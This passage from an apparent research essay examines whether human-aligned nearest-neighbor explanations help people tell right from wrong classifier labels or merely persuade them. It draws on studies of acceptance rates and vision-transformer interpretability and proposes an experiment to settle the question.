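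Defenders can say that training on human judgments may discourage the network from using hidden features. People wouldn't call two chest X-rays similar just because both have the same printed annotation, so a network trained on their judgments would have less reason to place the scans close together. This is a good argument for voting neighbors, where the distances determine the label, but it is weaker for looked-up neighbors, because a classifier could stop using the annotation for distances and still use it for labels.

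The argument fails completely for borrowed neighbors. An odd neighbor can show an engineer that the classifier relies on a logo or an annotation. Replacing it with a human-like neighbor hides the problem, and the classifier keeps making the same mistakes.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* goes further and calls pursuing plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue, because convincing people serves the aims of whoever provides the explanation. But people need to understand an explanation before they can use it, and Herman counts user understanding and trust among the ethical reasons for wanting explanations. A teacher who picks a clear example of a true principle isn't deceiving anyone. Making a faithful neighbor easier to recognize seems similar, as long as it doesn't make wrong labels harder to reject.

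Much of the dispute therefore depends on how much more often people accept right labels than wrong ones, which researchers can measure. Higher agreement could increase or decrease this difference.

### Why accuracy doesn't settle the question

Most studies of explanations report how often people reach the correct decision. Suppose a system gives advice on 100 cases with two possible answers each and is right on 80. Without neighbors, people accept 70 percent of its advice, whether it is right or wrong. They accept 56 pieces of right advice and reject 6 pieces of wrong advice, so they get 62 cases right. In general, if a share $p$ of the advice is right, and people accept a share $a_r$ of right advice and $a_w$ of wrong advice:

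$$\text{accuracy}=p\,a_r+(1-p)(1-a_w)$$

The table compares this starting point with three possible effects of adding neighbors.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No neighbors | 56 of 80 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 62 |
| People accept everything more often | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 74 |
| People become somewhat more selective | 64 of 80 (80%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 74 |
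| People become much more selective | 72 of 80 (90%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 84 |

In the second row, the neighbors are purely persuasive. People can't tell right advice from wrong any better than before, and they now accept 18 errors instead of 14. Accuracy still rises by 12 points, to 74 percent, because most of the advice is right. In the third row, accuracy is the same, but people accept only 10 errors. We therefore can't distinguish persuasion from appropriate reliance by accuracy alone. Nor can we conclude from the higher accuracy that people improve on the advice, since accepting all of it would give 80 percent.

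Other kinds of explanation show a similar persuasive pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to an AI system's advice raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. People corrected 37.7 percent of wrong advice with the explanations and 40.0 percent without them, a difference that could easily be chance. Performance improved, but the paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

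Some studies measure acceptance of correct and incorrect AI advice separately. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where the AI disagreed with a person's first answer. People switched 48 percent of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, compared with 34 percent when the AI was wrong. They could tell correct suggestions from wrong ones to some extent, but they often misjudged both.

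Chen and colleagues' results show that a less persuasive explanation can lead people to accept fewer errors but also fewer corrections. Across the two tasks combined, people who had first answered correctly resisted wrong advice in 24 of 38 cases with neighbors (63 percent) and 13 of 31 with feature weights (42 percent). When people had first answered incorrectly and the advice was right, they reached the correct answer in 26 of 42 cases with neighbors (62 percent) and 25 of 35 with feature weights (71 percent). These numbers are small, and overall accuracy was still higher with neighbors.

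### Confidence without understanding

If agreement with human judgments makes a network easier to understand, people should be better at predicting what its parts respond to. *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, from May 2026, tested this on six vision transformers, a common design for image networks. Two were trained on labeled images, and the other four were the general-purpose networks DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP. The analysis covered 377 participants.

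The researchers first broke each network's activity into thousands of features using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the activity as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Participants saw nine images that a feature responded to strongly, with heatmaps showing where, and a computer-generated image of what the feature responds to most. They then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photo. A click on the strongest spot scored 100, and a click on a spot with an average response scored 50.

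Networks that agreed more with people on the coarse comparisons in THINGS had features that were easier to locate (correlation 0.84, p = 0.036). Agreement on the finer comparisons in NIGHTS had no clear relationship with how easy the features were to locate (correlation −0.41, p = 0.418).

But with only six networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 0.05 level, so the result for NIGHTS is weak evidence. Colin and colleagues also describe fine agreement as uniformly high across the networks they tested. If fine agreement hardly differs between networks, it can't explain much of the difference in how understandable the networks are.

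The result for coarse agreement is also uncertain. The researchers ran 12 tests relating similarity judgments to their three measures of interpretability. Dividing the significance threshold by 12 to correct for this gives about 0.004, and none of the THINGS results meets it. How well people located features correlated even more strongly (0.91) with another property, how tightly a feature's response is concentrated in one part of an image. Concentrated responses and coarse agreement may occur together in these networks, and six networks are too few to separate the two.

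The DINOv2 results are the more relevant warning for neighbor displays. People located its features less accurately than any other network's, with a median score of 71, compared with 86 for the label-trained network of similar size. In a separate task, people described features in words and rated their confidence in each description from 1 to 5. Average confidence was highest for DINOv2's features, at 3.68, although different people's descriptions of the same feature agreed less than for any other network.

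Average confidence varied little, from 3.38 to 3.68, so DINOv2's lead is less important than the low agreement between descriptions. Still, people can feel that they understand a network's features when they don't. No one has tested whether human-like neighbors produce the same false confidence.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

A decisive experiment would vary how well the neighbors match human similarity judgments independently of which classifier they come from. Researchers could train two classifiers, one on labels alone and one on labels and human similarity judgments. They would check that the classifiers differ in agreement with humans on comparisons within a class, because overall scores can miss this difference. Some participants would then see each classifier's label with a neighbor from its own embedding space or from the other classifier's. Others would see the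 label alone or with a random photo of the same class. Repeating the experiment with several trained copies of each network would guard against a result that holds only for one pair.

The test photos should be ones that both classifiers label the same way, and perhaps half of those labels should be wrong. The butterfly experiment had only one misclassified photo, which gave just 30 answers per group about a wrong label. An 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in acceptance of wrong labels from 50 to 40 percent requires about 385 independent answers per condition, and more if each person answers several times.

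Such a high error rate could change how people respond. Ford and colleagues found that as the share of errors rose from 3 to 30 percent, people trusted the classifier less but rated the errors as more correct (1.93, up from 1.23). Researchers would therefore need to keep the error rate the same in every condition and repeat part of the experiment at a realistic rate.

The main results would be the shares of right and wrong labels that people accept. If human-like neighbors lead people to accept fewer wrong labels but no fewer right ones, they help people judge decisions. If they increase acceptance of both by similar amounts, they are only more persuasive. HIVE's four-option task would be a useful addition because people choose between competing explanations without seeing the class names, so they can't rely on what they already know about a species.

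Researchers can't tell from acceptance whether the source of the neighbors matters. When both classifiers give the same label, a participant who sees a particular neighbor sees the same screen whichever classifier made the decision. To detect a difference, researchers would have to ask people to predict what the classifier will do next, a test Jacovi and Goldberg call forward simulation. After seeing a set of decisions with neighbors, participants could predict the labels the classifier would give altered photos, such as a moth with a different leaf behind it or with another moth's wing pattern.

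The two classifiers would sometimes label these altered photos differently, so researchers could score each prediction against both. If neighbors from each space help people most in predicting the classifier that uses that space, they show something about how that classifier works. If they help equally with both, people have learned something about moths but nothing specific to the classifier they are supposed to be checking.
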